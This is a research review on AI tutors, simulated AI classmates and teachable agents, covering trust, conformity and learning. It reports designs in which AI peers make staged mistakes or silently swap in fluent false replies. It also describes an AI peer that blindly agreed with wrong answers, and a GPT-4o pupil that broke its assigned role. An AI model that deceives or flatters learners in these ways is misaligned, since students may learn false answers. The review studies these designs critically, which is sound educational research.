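The mixed result makes sense, because a phrase that accompanies every answer doesn't help learners tell which answers are wrong. They can check every answer, which is tiring, or discount them all and lose the good explanations with the bad. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make the expressions of doubt more credible, and to keep learners working at the subject when they turn away from the chatbot. As in their earlier study, they did not assign learners to groups purely by chance. Research outside schools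 is consistent with this result. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept an AI's answers, without improving accuracy.

Doubt would be more useful if it appeared only where the model was likely to be wrong. A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible next words, so researchers can calculate how strongly it favours one answer over the alternatives. Users normally don't see these probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed American adults a model's answers with its usual explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and the model's probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people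 did.

In a second experiment, with 179 participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording of the explanations to convey low, medium or high confidence. People's estimates moved with the wording. In the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, their estimates were more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Selective doubt helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but this was a simulation. The researchers afterwards picked out the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, and nobody used a chatbot that adjusted its own wording this way. Participants also judged answers without having to learn from them, and the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are now old. The method depends on how well the model's confidence predicts its accuracy. If a tutor is confident about a false step in a proof,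 it will express no doubt, and a student who has come to rely on such warnings will be less inclined to check.

People's experience with a system can also outweigh the confidence it expresses. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that an AI's stated confidence influenced whether people believed it was right, but that the accuracy people observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its advice. This is a difficulty for students, who have to find out which of a tutor's answers were right before they can judge its accuracy.

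### Why shorter answers helped with some errors

Li and colleagues also tested a chatbot that gave shorter answers. Learners became better at detecting errors that involved a logical fallacy, but they did not consult other resources more often.

A likely reason is that a reader can find a logical error within the reply itself. Even without knowing the subject, a careful beginner can notice that the conclusion doesn't follow from the steps, and the gap is easier to see in four lines than in four paragraphs. A shorter reply doesn't make a false date or formula easier to spot, because the student has to check it against another source.

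Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that people were less likely to accept an AI's wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. They gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI. For example, the AI said yes when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83% of those that had consistent ones. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference. All the replies were under 180 words, and Kim and colleagues caution that contradictions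 may have little effect when a reply is long and technical.

Shorter answers also remove a misleading sign of quality. Steyvers and colleagues found that people had more confidence in an answer when its explanation was longer, even when the extra length did not make the answer more accurate.

Shortening answers can also remove explanations that students need. Kim and colleagues' participants agreed with correct, unsourced AI answers 78% of the time when the answers included an explanation and 67% of the time when they didn't. Explanations also raised agreement with wrong answers, from 78% to 83%. Removing them would therefore lower agreement with right and wrong answers alike, much as a blanket warning does, and would defeat the purpose of a tutor. Li and colleagues tested a milder change, a chatbot that gave shorter replies.

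### Citations that students can open

Some of the undergraduates in Bo and colleagues' trial asked for references to a textbook or course material so they could check what the tutor told them. Kim and colleagues tested something similar by adding three clickable links to half of the AI's answers. The links were real and relevant, and the pages they led to were mostly accurate.

The table compares the results with those of the Estonian text. Each cell gives the figure without the measure, then with it, and d′ is a rough estimate from the group averages.

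| Measure | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on ChatGPT's limits (Puppart and Aru) | 44% → 51% | 19% → 37% | 0.73 → 0.37 |
| Links under bare answers (Kim and colleagues) | 22% → 32% | 33% → 27% | −0.33 → 0.15 |
| Links under explained answers (Kim and colleagues) | 17% → 23% | 22% → 20% | −0.17 → 0.10 |

Links made people reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones, and no warning in these trials did both. The values of d′ start below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Even with links, participants accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

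One obstacle is that people seldom open the links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a link reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not open any. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links do not necessarily account for the whole difference.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even when the citations were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. A tutor that gives irrelevant references could therefore be more dangerous than one that gives none, because students who don't check them may trust its answers more.

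Alan, an assistant for a large introductory programming course at the University of Toronto, already cites lecture slides, notes and recordings in each response (Emara, 2026). More than 250 students asked it over 2,000 questions. The evaluation relied on usage records and a survey, so it does not show whether the citations helped students catch mistakes. A trial like Kim and colleagues', with school students and a tutor's explanations, would be more useful than another satisfaction survey.

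### Lessons in finding the AI's errors

Four minutes of reading may be too little to teach anyone to judge an AI's answers. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) instead tested a two-hour workshop with French pupils aged 13 to 15. Those who attended learned how language models work and fail, discussed common faults in AI answers, and practised judging whether an answer met their goal and deciding what to ask next. Two days later, 116 pupils (76 who had attended and 40 who had not) solved six science problems with an AI. For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to ask the AI. The pupils did not know that half of these questions left out important information, which made a vague or incomplete answer likely.

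Workshop pupils accepted fewer of the poor suggestions than the other group (51.5% against 66.7%) and about as many of the good ones (74.4% against 79.2%, not a reliable difference). When they used a poor suggestion, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, against 28% in the other group. Their judgements of whether the AI's answers were correct also matched the quality of the question more closely. The workshop seems to have helped pupils tell good suggestions from poor ones, whereas the Estonian text had made its readers suspicious.

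The evidence is still modest. Clerc and colleagues used d′ to measure how well pupils distinguished good suggestions from poor ones when deciding which to accept. The workshop group scored higher (0.53 against 0.28), but the difference was not statistically significant. Whole classes attended or missed the workshop according to their timetables, so the groups may have differed beforehand. The faulty answers mostly lacked information, and a pupil who notices that an answer is vague might still believe one that is precise and false. Scores on the science problems were slightly higher after the workshop (11.4 against 10.3 out of 20), but pupils had the AI beside them throughout, so these scores do not show lasting learning.

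Finding factual errors is harder, even when students know they are there. *VArsity* (2025) reports on 30 power-engineering students who had to find three mistakes in a solution by ChatGPT o1. Eleven found all three and seven found none. One student had first solved the problem alone, reached the same wrong answer as ChatGPT, and then did not know how to proceed. An exercise like this tests knowledge of the material, so it needs to come after students have learned it.

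Teachers also have few natural AI errors for students to correct. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied 318 university students. In a game theory course, those who corrected the AI's mistakes tended to do better in the exam afterwards, though this may be partly because students with more prior knowledge were more likely to engage critically with the AI. The Python course had no such group to study because GPT-4o got almost all the assignment problems right.

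Teachers can get around this by planting errors. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this approach in a programming course with 917 students at the University of Auckland. Students described a task in words and an AI wrote the code. Whenever the code was correct, the software tried to replace it with a version containing a small, realistic bug, and ran that version to make sure it failed. Students knew from the start that the AI was likely to make mistakes. They were more likely to edit the code directly after a planted bug than after a failure caused by their own unclear instructions, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed. Many described the exercise as useful practice in reading and checking code.

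But the students could run tests that showed when the code had failed. They practised finding and repairing a fault they knew existed, whereas a student reading a tutor's explanation has to first suspect that there is one. Pădurean and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without planted bugs, so the study cannot show that the practice made students better at judging AI output later.

*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a tool that lets children write instructions for a chatbot and test it. If the instructions are vague or incoherent, the software replaces the chatbot's replies with fluent but false ones, with no sign of the change on the screen. The false replies stop once the instructions improve. This gives children practice at noticing errors, but it could also teach them that good instructions make a chatbot reliable, which is not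 true outside the exercise.

A more direct approach is to teach students which kinds of question an AI gets wrong. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) notes that an earlier attempt at this did not make people more accurate when they worked with an AI, but argues that accuracy is the wrong test, because someone may correctly predict that the AI will fail on a problem and still be unable to solve it. The study instead measures how well people predict whether the AI will succeed on a given question. A correct prediction of failure is useful even to a student who can't solve the problem, since it is a reason to take it to a teacher.

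## How AI classmates influence students

Warnings and lessons about AI errors mostly prepare students to doubt a single tutor. An AI classmate has less authority than a tutor, but students may go along with it for other reasons, such as wanting to fit in or seeing that everyone else agrees. In a simulated classroom, the classmates who agree can be half a dozen agents running on the same language model.

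### How a simulated classroom runs

SimClass, a system from Tsinghua University in Beijing, puts a student in an online lesson where all the other participants are AI agents. *Simulating Classroom Education with LLM-Empowered Agents* (Zhang, Zhang-Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with a teacher, a teaching assistant and four classmates. The Class Clown lightens the mood, the Deep Thinker raises points that challenge the lesson, the Note Taker shares summaries, and the Inquisitive Mind asks questions.

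Another agent, which the student never sees, manages the lesson. It reads the material taught so far and the conversation, then picks which agent acts next and what it does. Only the teacher can present the script or move to the next slide, but any agent can join a discussion. After each action, the system waits until the student types something or a set time runs out, and then the manager picks again.

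In one session, a student said they wanted to eat steak. The Inquisitive Mind described a robot chef that could cook one to the student's taste, then brought the conversation back to the day's topic, artificial intelligence, and the teacher continued from there.

MAIC works in much the same way. *From MOOC to MAIC* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presented it as a new kind of massive open online course. *Student engagement in collaborative learning with AI agents* (Hao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes its "director agents", which choose the speaker and also set the pace of the class. Its classmates are the Sparker, the Questioner, the Thinker and another Note Taker.

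In SimClass, teachers prepare the slides and lecture script, while in MAIC, teachers and teaching assistants prepare them with AI agents. In both systems, a teacher can check the slides and script in advance, but not the discussion. When a student gives a wrong answer, the manager's choice of speaker may determine whether the next message is a correction, a joke or another agent's agreement.

### Lessons with and without the classmates

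More than 400 university students tried SimClass, and 118 of them finished a whole course. Those who sent more messages tended to score higher on the quizzes. The correlation was about 0.33, which accounts for roughly a ninth of the variation in scores, and it may exist because keen students both write more and study harder.

Li and Zheng report that MAIC's first two courses had over 500 volunteers. Hao and colleagues studied a course on artificial intelligence in which 312 students enrolled and 110 finished. They sorted the finishers into active questioners, responsive navigators and silent listeners. All of these students had AI classmates, so the results cannot show what effect the classmates had.

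Zhang and colleagues compared SimClass with and without AI classmates by having another 48 students take the first chapter of a course in one of three versions: the full classroom, a classroom with only the teacher and assistant, or a lecture in which students could not type at all. Students wrote shorter messages without the classmates, averaging 13.9 words instead of 18.9 in the course on artificial intelligence and 8.2 instead of 15.5 in a course on how to study at university. Students also rated the full classroom higher for helping them think and for making them feel they were among other people.

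The comparison provides little evidence about learning. The researchers gave a brief test afterwards, but they used it to check whether students had paid attention and discarded the data of anyone who scored below 50%. If one version had taught students badly, excluding these students would have removed some of the evidence. The groups were also small, with 48 students spread over three versions of two courses.

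Zhang and colleagues report that about 90% of what students said in SimClass was unprompted, compared with 11 or 12% in ordinary classrooms with human teachers. But the 90% seems to include speech from the AI classmates, which were instructed to speak up, because the analysis counts talk between students and each class had only one human student.

### Children who followed three robots

The clearest evidence that artificial peers can make children give wrong answers comes from research with robots, done several years before AI classmates ran on language models. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated a 1951 experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. Asch asked people to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but each participant first heard several other people, all working for Asch, give the same wrong answer. Participants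 gave the group's wrong answer in 32% of these trials.

Vollmer and colleagues replaced the other people with three Nao robots, humanoids 58 centimetres tall. The robots sat at the table, blinked, moved their fingers and looked at the screen before answering aloud in different voices. Sometimes a robot then looked at the participant for a second and a half to add a little pressure. The participant always answered last. In 12 of the 18 trials, all three robots gave the same wrong answer.

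The researchers first tested 60 adults. Twenty did the task alone, 20 with three people who gave wrong answers and 20 with the robots. Adults in the group with three people were significantly less accurate than those who worked alone, and 83% of their errors matched the wrong answer those people gave. The robots had no detectable effect. This counts against the strongest form of the social-actor hypothesis, that everybody responds socially to machines without thinking.

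Researchers tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 at a primary school in Plymouth, England, randomly assigning 22 to sit with robots and 21 to work alone. When the robots were wrong, the children with them were significantly less accurate than those working alone, and 74% of their errors matched the robots' answer. Each trial offered two wrong lines, so if the children had found both equally plausible, about half of their errors would have matched by chance. When the robots were right, the children with them did at least as well as the others, which makes it unlikely that the robots' presence had merely distracted them.

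The children could see the right answer, so lack of knowledge does not explain their mistakes. They may have wanted to fit in with the robots. They may also have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots and treated them as participants. Vollmer and colleagues could not rule out this second explanation. Pupils might go along with AI classmates for the same reason, since they know that a teacher chose them.

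The study was small and had only slightly more than a 70% chance of detecting even a fairly large effect. It had no comparison group of children who sat with other children, because it is hard to get several children to act a part convincingly, so it cannot show whether robots sway children more or less than human classmates do. It also did not test anyone between 9 and 18, the age range of most secondary school pupils.

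An AI classmate in a chat window has no body, voice or gaze, so it may exert less pressure than a robot at the pupil's table. But schoolwork is seldom as clear-cut as judging the length of a line, and a pupil who is unsure of an answer has another reason to follow the group, because the others might know better. Psychologists call this informational influence, and the effect of wanting to fit in normative influence.

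### Groups of AI advisers

Adults resisted the robots, but groups of language-model agents have shifted adults' opinions. Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 93 adults discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The full set of arguments was the same in every group, whether one agent made them all or several took turns. The agents agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other.

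When three agents disagreed with participants, the participants' opinions moved towards the agents' by an average of 0.51 points on a six-point scale. With a single agent, they moved 0.16 points away from the agent's. The arguments were the same, so the difference must have come from the number of agents. Five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one did, although participants felt more pressure to agree with five. Song and colleagues suggest that such a large, united group made some people hold more firmly to their own opinions.

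Participants felt more pressure to agree when there were more agents, but they did not rate several agents as more informative than one. One participant said the agents were like "a high school clique". Another felt like an outsider when the host agent announced that the others all agreed. However, few participants described any pressure in their own words (one with a single agent, four with three agents and six with five). Younger adults were more susceptible in some comparisons, which is a reason to study teenagers but does not show how teenagers would respond.

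These were matters of opinion, but *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used questions with right answers. In its main experiment, 260 adults in an online study in Japanese predicted from short profiles whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They then read advice from one, three or five AIs and answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

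People were more accurate with three AI advisers than with one on questions about income (about 74% against 71%) and dating (68% against 64%), but there was no clear difference on reoffending. Having five advisers did not improve accuracy further. The benefit depended on whether the advisers agreed. The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from that of most of the three AIs.

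| Task | Moved to the right answer when most AIs were right: unanimous / split | Kept the right answer when most AIs were wrong: unanimous / split |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 42% / 75% |
| Dating | 59% / 37% | 32% / 65% |

Unanimous advice was more persuasive than split advice, whether it was right or wrong. On the income task, people who had started with the right answer gave it up about four times in five when all three AIs contradicted them, and two times in five when only two did. Each question had only two possible answers, so the third AI then agreed with the participant.

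Part of this gap may come from the questions. The researchers did not assign panels to agree or disagree, and a profile that misled all three AIs may also have made people less sure of their own answers. The result still fits the older research on human groups that Vollmer and colleagues describe, in which a single dissenter greatly reduced conformity, even when the dissenter gave a different wrong answer.

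### Why several AI classmates are not several witnesses

Students often have good reason to take notice when classmates agree. If three classmates work independently and each is right 80% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 51.2% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). So if they all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, that answer is right 98.5% of the time (0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008)).

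Now suppose that the three classmates are copies of one model and make all the same errors. All three are then wrong together 20% of the time, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than one classmate's answer.

Real AI classmates probably fall somewhere in between. Language models generate text with some randomness, and different prompts can lead one model to different answers. Let *s* be the share of questions on which the three classmates answer as one, and suppose they answer independently on the rest. Then

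chance that all three are wrong = *s* × 0.2 + (1 − *s*) × 0.008

| Questions on which they answer as one | All three wrong | Unanimous yes-or-no answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 98.5% |
| Half | 10.4% | 86.3% |
| All | 20% | 80% |

Even when the three AI classmates share only half of their answers, all three are wrong at once 13 times as often as independent classmates would be. A student who treats them as three separate sources will be far too confident.

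The agents in systems now in use probably share many of their mistakes. SimClass ran every agent on GLM-4 in its main trial, and Tsinghua University says that a GLM model also powers MAIC. SimClass agents also read the conversation before they speak, so one agent can build on another's mistake. Using different models would not prevent this unless the agents also answered before seeing one another's messages.

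Four AI classmates with different names and personalities look as varied as human classmates, but they may differ only in their prompts and so make the same errors. Human classmates can share errors too, especially if the same teacher or textbook misled them, but they come to a lesson with different histories, and a student usually knows something about each of them.

Song and colleagues think their participants partly understood this, and took the agents' agreement as repetition. Some of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants did treat the number of advisers who agreed as evidence. One wrote that after repeated disagreement "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". This was less of a mistake than it would be in SimClass, because the advisers were separate statistical models that the researchers chose for their varied predictions. A language model only put the advisers' reasons into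 words.

### What makes an AI seem like a peer

Group pressure should matter more if students see the agents as fellow learners. Joo and Ko (2025), in *[AI peers] are people learning from the same standpoint*, surveyed 56 Korean high-school students who had done a simulated science internship in English. An AI mentor guided the work, and two AI teammates helped plan an experiment. All three appeared in videos that people had scripted.

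The students rated the characters highly for trust (3.51 out of 4) and for helping them learn (3.54). One felt more attached to the teammates than to the mentor because they were "learning from the same standpoint". Another liked that the teammates asked the mentor about difficulties the student was having. Trusting the characters was reasonable here because their scripts did not vary. However, the ratings combine the mentor with the teammates, and they measure how students felt about the characters rather than what they learned.

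*Designing AI Peers for Collaborative Mathematical Problem Solving with Middle School Students* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-day summer camp in the United States where 24 students aged 11 to 14 solved problems with each other and with two AI peers, Alice and Bob, then designed AI peers of their own. The students wanted a peer that was good at mathematics but deferred to them, gave hints and checked their work before offering answers, and let them control when and how much it spoke. They preferred a friendly, knowledgeable peer to one with an exaggerated personality.

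An AI classmate that is better at mathematics than the students but waits to be asked for help seems more like a polite tutor than an equal. It would regain some of the authority that a classmate is supposed to lack, because students who know about its ability have good reason to accept its answers.

*Exploring AI Peer in Collaborative Mathematics Learning* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven researchers in fields such as educational technology. Before the interview, each played the part of a student and solved quadratic equations with an AI peer for about 20 minutes. They thought the AI was more like a peer when it reasoned tentatively, asked for their ideas and made mistakes. It felt like a tutor when it gave the answer too early or insisted on a fixed order of steps.

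The researchers disagreed about how capable an AI peer should be. One found the AI peer-like because it was "not very clever", while another did not want a partner "as stupid as I am". Lin and colleagues conclude that being like a peer and being useful are separate goals, and that designers may have to trade some of one for the other.

The AI's blind agreement damaged trust. One participant could not tell whether it agreed because the answer was right or because it did not know. A second worried that it would keep reinforcing mistakes. But a third, who gave a wrong answer and saw the AI accept it, said this felt "like a real human peer". These participants were adults who knew the mathematics and could recognise when the AI was wrong to agree. A student learning quadratics might have had the same pleasant feeling and learned the wrong answer.

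### Pretending not to know

An AI classmate's mistakes can be real or staged. In Lin and colleagues' study, they were real, because the agent ran on a small language model that sometimes made errors. Alice and Bob, the AI peers in Lyu and colleagues' system, made mistakes that were partly staged. For each problem, the system held a verified solution and gave each peer an altered version containing misconceptions typical of students that age. Alice was the weaker of the two and was easily persuaded, while Bob needed a better argument. When a student corrected a misunderstanding, the system updated that peer's version of the solution.

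There is a reasonable case for this kind of pretence. Teachers do it when they ask questions they already know the answers to, and a student who explains an error to Alice practises explaining whether or not Alice needed the help. An AI that solved everything immediately would also probably not be a believable classmate for an 11-year-old.

Telling students that a classmate is an AI does not tell them that some of its mistakes are deliberate. In Joo and Ko's study, the teacher explained beforehand that the characters were AI, and the students still rated them highly, so disclosing this need not spoil the exercise. Disclosing the deliberate mistakes might weaken it a little more, since students would start looking for them. As far as these studies show, no trial has compared the two kinds of disclosure.

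Pretended doubt also makes real doubt harder to recognise. Steyvers and colleagues found that adults can use a model's wording to judge which answers to check when that wording matches the model's confidence. An AI classmate that hesitates because of its prompt doesn't give students this help. It may say "I'm not sure" before a correct fact and state a real error without hesitating. Students cannot tell the staged errors from the real ones, and neither can a teacher reading the conversation afterwards unless the system records which errors were staged.

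A system like Lyu and colleagues' already tracks what each AI peer is supposed to believe, so it could also keep a list of the errors the peers are meant to make. It could then make sure that someone corrects each one before the lesson ends. Unplanned errors would need a separate check.

### Disagreeing on purpose

Designers can also use disagreement to make students think. *Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments in which university students discussed scientific reasoning with two animated agents, a tutor and a fellow student. At certain points the agents contradicted each other or gave wrong opinions, then asked the student which opinion had more scientific merit.

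The contradictions did not help students who were not confused by them, but students who were confused scored substantially higher on later tests, including tests that applied the ideas to new cases. The researchers inferred confusion mainly from students' answers right after a contradiction, because students' own reports of confusion barely changed. The researchers could control the contradictions but not who became confused, so the confused students may have differed from the rest, perhaps by paying closer attention.

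This fits Steinbach and colleagues' finding that learners seemed to gain from working out what was wrong with faulty mathematics feedback. In both cases, the benefit depended on the learner noticing a problem. An open contradiction between two agents is hard to miss, unlike an error that a single tutor states confidently.

Tsuchiya and Baba's results suggest that a dissenter could also stop a group of agents from talking a student out of a right answer. But people facing a split panel were less likely to accept a correction they needed. When the disagreement was greater, with five AIs split three to two, people's accuracy did not improve after they read the advice.

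When an AI classmate disagrees with a student because it was prompted to, the disagreement gives no independent evidence about which answer is right. It is useful because the student has to choose between the answers, ideally by comparing the reasons for each. This works only if the student knows enough to compare them and the lesson eventually settles the question.

### Attachment and time with other people

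Some students become fond of artificial classmates. In Joo and Ko's study, one student felt attached to Anika and Jimmy after knowing them for less than an hour. Others in the class did not, and one wrote that it was hard to become attached to a character who could not hold a two-way conversation. Agents built on language models can now hold such conversations, so reactions to scripted videos may understate what students would feel about them.

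The longest school studies used robots. Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan (2007), in *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center*, placed a small humanoid robot in a class of toddlers over five months. By the end, the children had come to treat it as a peer rather than a toy. When the researchers limited the robot's behaviour, the quality of the interaction quickly got worse, and it recovered when they restored the full range.

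*Interactive Robots as Social Partners and Peer Tutors for Children* (Kanda, Hirano and colleagues, 2004) describes an 18-day trial at a Japanese elementary school, where two robots spoke English with first- and sixth-grade pupils who came near them. The pupils visited often in the first week and much less in the second, and the sixth graders lost interest faster. Pupils who kept coming improved more in English, though they may have been the ones who already liked English.

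Evidence about loneliness comes from chatbots in general. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (Tamai and Dan, 2026) summarises a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues, in which the kind of chatbot use the researchers assigned made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but lonely people may turn to chatbots more in the first place.

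In their own study, Tamai and Dan simulated a class of 20 students who could take their worries to friends or to an AI counsellor. No people took part, and Tamai and Dan say the results do not measure effects on human users. When the counsellor affirmed everything, the simulated students ended up less self-reliant and more dependent on AI than in a class without the counsellor. A language model scored the effect of each consultation, and the program's rules already made students who depended on AI less likely to chat with classmates.

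The worry that AI classmates will take the place of human ones is therefore still untested. Zhang and colleagues warn that the agents in SimClass cannot replace real students in helping learners develop social skills, self-esteem or a sense of belonging to a group. What makes these agents attractive could also plausibly cause harm. Lin and colleagues' participants felt less embarrassed about making mistakes in front of an AI, and graduate students similarly turned to AI to avoid asking a person for help. A shy pupil might practise with an AI before speaking in class, or might talk to the AI instead of speaking in class.

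AI classmates probably influence students differently when other students are present. A SimClass student is alone with the agents, whereas on the third day of Lyu and colleagues' camp, two or three students shared a computer and worked with Alice and Bob. In the Japanese trial, too, most children who went to talk to the robot had friends with them.

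## Teaching an AI pupil

An AI pupil of the older kind can answer only from what the student has taught it, whereas students who work with an AI tutor or AI classmates have to judge answers that come from other sources. Researchers at Vanderbilt and Stanford universities developed one such pupil, Betty's Brain, for science topics that involve cause and effect, such as river life or climate change.

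### How Betty's Brain works

*Intelligent User Interface Design for Teachable Agent Systems* (Davis, Leelawong and colleagues) describes an early version with three modes. In the teaching mode, the student draws a map of boxes joined by arrows, and marks each causal arrow to show whether the first thing increases or decreases the second. In the query mode, the student asks, for example, what happens to fish when algae increase. The agent, Betty, follows the arrows from cause to effect to answer and, if asked, explains the answer link by link. In the quiz mode, Betty answers a set of prepared questions and a second character, a teacher, marks them. The software finds what is missing by comparing the student's map with an expert's. The teacher first points the student to the reading, then names the missing idea or link, and finally says what to change.

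Reasoning along a single chain of arrows works like multiplying plus and minus signs. Suppose a student teaches Betty about a river using three arrows, one of which is wrong.

| Arrow | Student's map | Repaired map |
|---|---|---|
| Dead algae → bacteria | + | + |
| Bacteria → oxygen | + | − |
| Oxygen → fish | + | + |
| Result of more dead algae | More fish | Fewer fish |

On a quiz question about what happens to fish when dead algae increase, Betty answers that fish increase, and the teacher marks this wrong. The student asks for an explanation, and Betty works backwards, saying that fish increase because oxygen increases, and oxygen increases because bacteria increase. The student knows that fish need oxygen, so they suspect the arrow from bacteria to oxygen. According to the reading, bacteria use up oxygen as they break down dead matter. The student changes that arrow to a minus and asks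 again, and this time Betty answers that fish decrease.

A quiz exposes only the errors that change an answer. If the student had also marked the arrow from oxygen to fish as a minus, the two mistakes would have cancelled out and Betty would have given the right answer from an incorrect map. A shorter question, about what bacteria do to oxygen, would have revealed the problem.

Davis and colleagues observed 12 high-achieving fifth-graders in Nashville in 2002 and found them less methodical than this. By the third one-hour session, the children were running the quiz almost 14 times on average, but asking Betty less than one question between quizzes. They typically changed two or three things to fix one answer, which often made correct answers wrong, and most finished with maps that were not very accurate. Some drew an arrow backwards and could not find the mistake until an adult helped. In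 a later version, Betty refused to take a quiz until the student had asked her a question to check her reasoning.

### The protégé effect

Students may work harder to teach an agent than to learn for themselves, which researchers call the protégé effect. In one of two studies that Catherine Chase and colleagues reported in 2009, eighth-graders learned biology with software called Betty's Brain. Some believed they were teaching an agent, while others used the same software but believed they were learning for themselves. Those who thought they were teaching spent more time on reading and other learning activities and learned more. Lower achievers benefited most.

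The other study asked fifth-graders to think aloud as they learned how the body produces a fever. *Interactive Metacognition*, by Schwartz, Chase and colleagues, gives details of what appears to be the same experiment. Some children answered six questions themselves in a quiz game, while others had their agent answer. They could then reread the text and revise their maps to prepare for a harder round. All the children with agents playing prepared, compared with two thirds of those playing for themselves. Among the children who prepared, those with agents playing also spent significantly longer on it.

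One proposed cause is a sense of responsibility. The children knew the agent was a program, but they talked as if it had a mind and as if its failures were partly their fault. One child said, "I didn't teach him right."

Chase and colleagues also suggest that an agent protects students from the pain of failure. In the recordings, children with agents made nearly three times as many remarks about who was to blame as children playing for themselves, and they divided the blame between themselves and the agent. They also expressed distress more often, 0.62 times per wrong answer compared with 0.02. This seems to contradict the suggestion, but children may be more willing to admit a failure when they can share it than when they have to bear it alone. A third suggestion is that the map makes a failure look fixable, since the student can always revise it.

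Schwartz and colleagues add a cognitive cause. It is hard to solve a problem while checking one's own reasoning, and an agent takes over the solving. They cite a study in which young children, at the limit of their counting ability, noticed errors in an adult's counting better than in their own.

A longer classroom experiment tested whether teaching Betty helped students more than drawing maps for themselves. Over seven lessons, 51 fifth-graders made maps of a river ecosystem. Some taught Betty, while others drew their own maps and got equivalent feedback from a software coach. Those who taught made better maps, and did so again six weeks later, when everyone taught Betty about a new topic. A third group taught a version of Betty that also prompted them to use good study habits, such as checking her answers. This group did even better at first, but lost most of its lead over the other teaching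 group once the prompts stopped. In a separate study, similar prompts helped students who were teaching but not students who were working for themselves.

The 51-pupil experiment measured the quality of the map, which is what the software trains, so the benefit for ordinary tests could be smaller. In another study, of two sixth-grade classes learning about climate change, the class that taught Betty also did better on written tests, especially on questions with several causal steps. However, the researchers compared whole classes, whose results may have differed for other reasons.

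### Checking instead of deferring

Betty's answers about the river come only from the map the student drew, so the student has little reason to defer to her. When she gives a wrong answer, the cause is usually an arrow that the student drew wrongly or left out, and the student can check the map on the screen. Schwartz and colleagues found that the agents' scores correlated with those of the 30 sixth-graders who had taught them, so an agent's mistakes are a rough guide to what the student who taught it has not understood.

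But this only protects students from trusting the agent too much, and they can still miss their own misconceptions. A student who believes that bacteria produce oxygen will find Betty's answer about the fish sensible, because it follows from the same belief. The student needs the quiz and the reading to discover the error, and without them could reinforce it by teaching it to the AI pupil.

A language model playing a pupil in a chat window has no map to inspect. Students may also expect it to know the material, because language models have a reputation for knowing things. Kucharavy, Vallez and Percia David (2025), in *LLMs Protégés*, tested such a pupil with first-year management students taking an algorithms course in Switzerland. They instructed a chatbot to make one kind of error about how long algorithms take to run, told students that it was ignorant of one course topic, and offered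 bonus marks for finding out which. Only eight of the 75 students tried, and five found a valid error. In later interviews, some of those who had tried without success said they had thought looking for errors was futile, because they assumed the chatbot knew the material better than they did, even though they had been told of its ignorance.

The five students who succeeded improved by 0.72 points more between two exams than the non-participants did, on a 1-to-6 scale and excluding bonus marks. This is weak evidence that the exercise caused the gain, because there were only five students, they had volunteered, and the instructor knew who they were when grading.

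### Making a model hold back what it knows

Betty starts with an empty map, but a language model can usually explain the lesson before the student begins teaching it. Jin, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teach AI How to Code*, asked 15 people new to Python to teach binary search, a way of finding an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. The pupil was GPT-4, prompted to act as a struggling student. Two thirds of the participants found its competence awkward. "He is so much smarter than me," one said. The pupil also did most of the explaining, sending 133 messages that set out the material, while the participants sent 61.

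Stricter prompts may not keep a model in the role of a student. In *Chrysalis* (2025), Arun, Vader and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to "under no circumstances" give up that role, but it did so in one conversation. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the value of a simulated student depends on controlling what it knows, and that fluent conversation is not sufficient.

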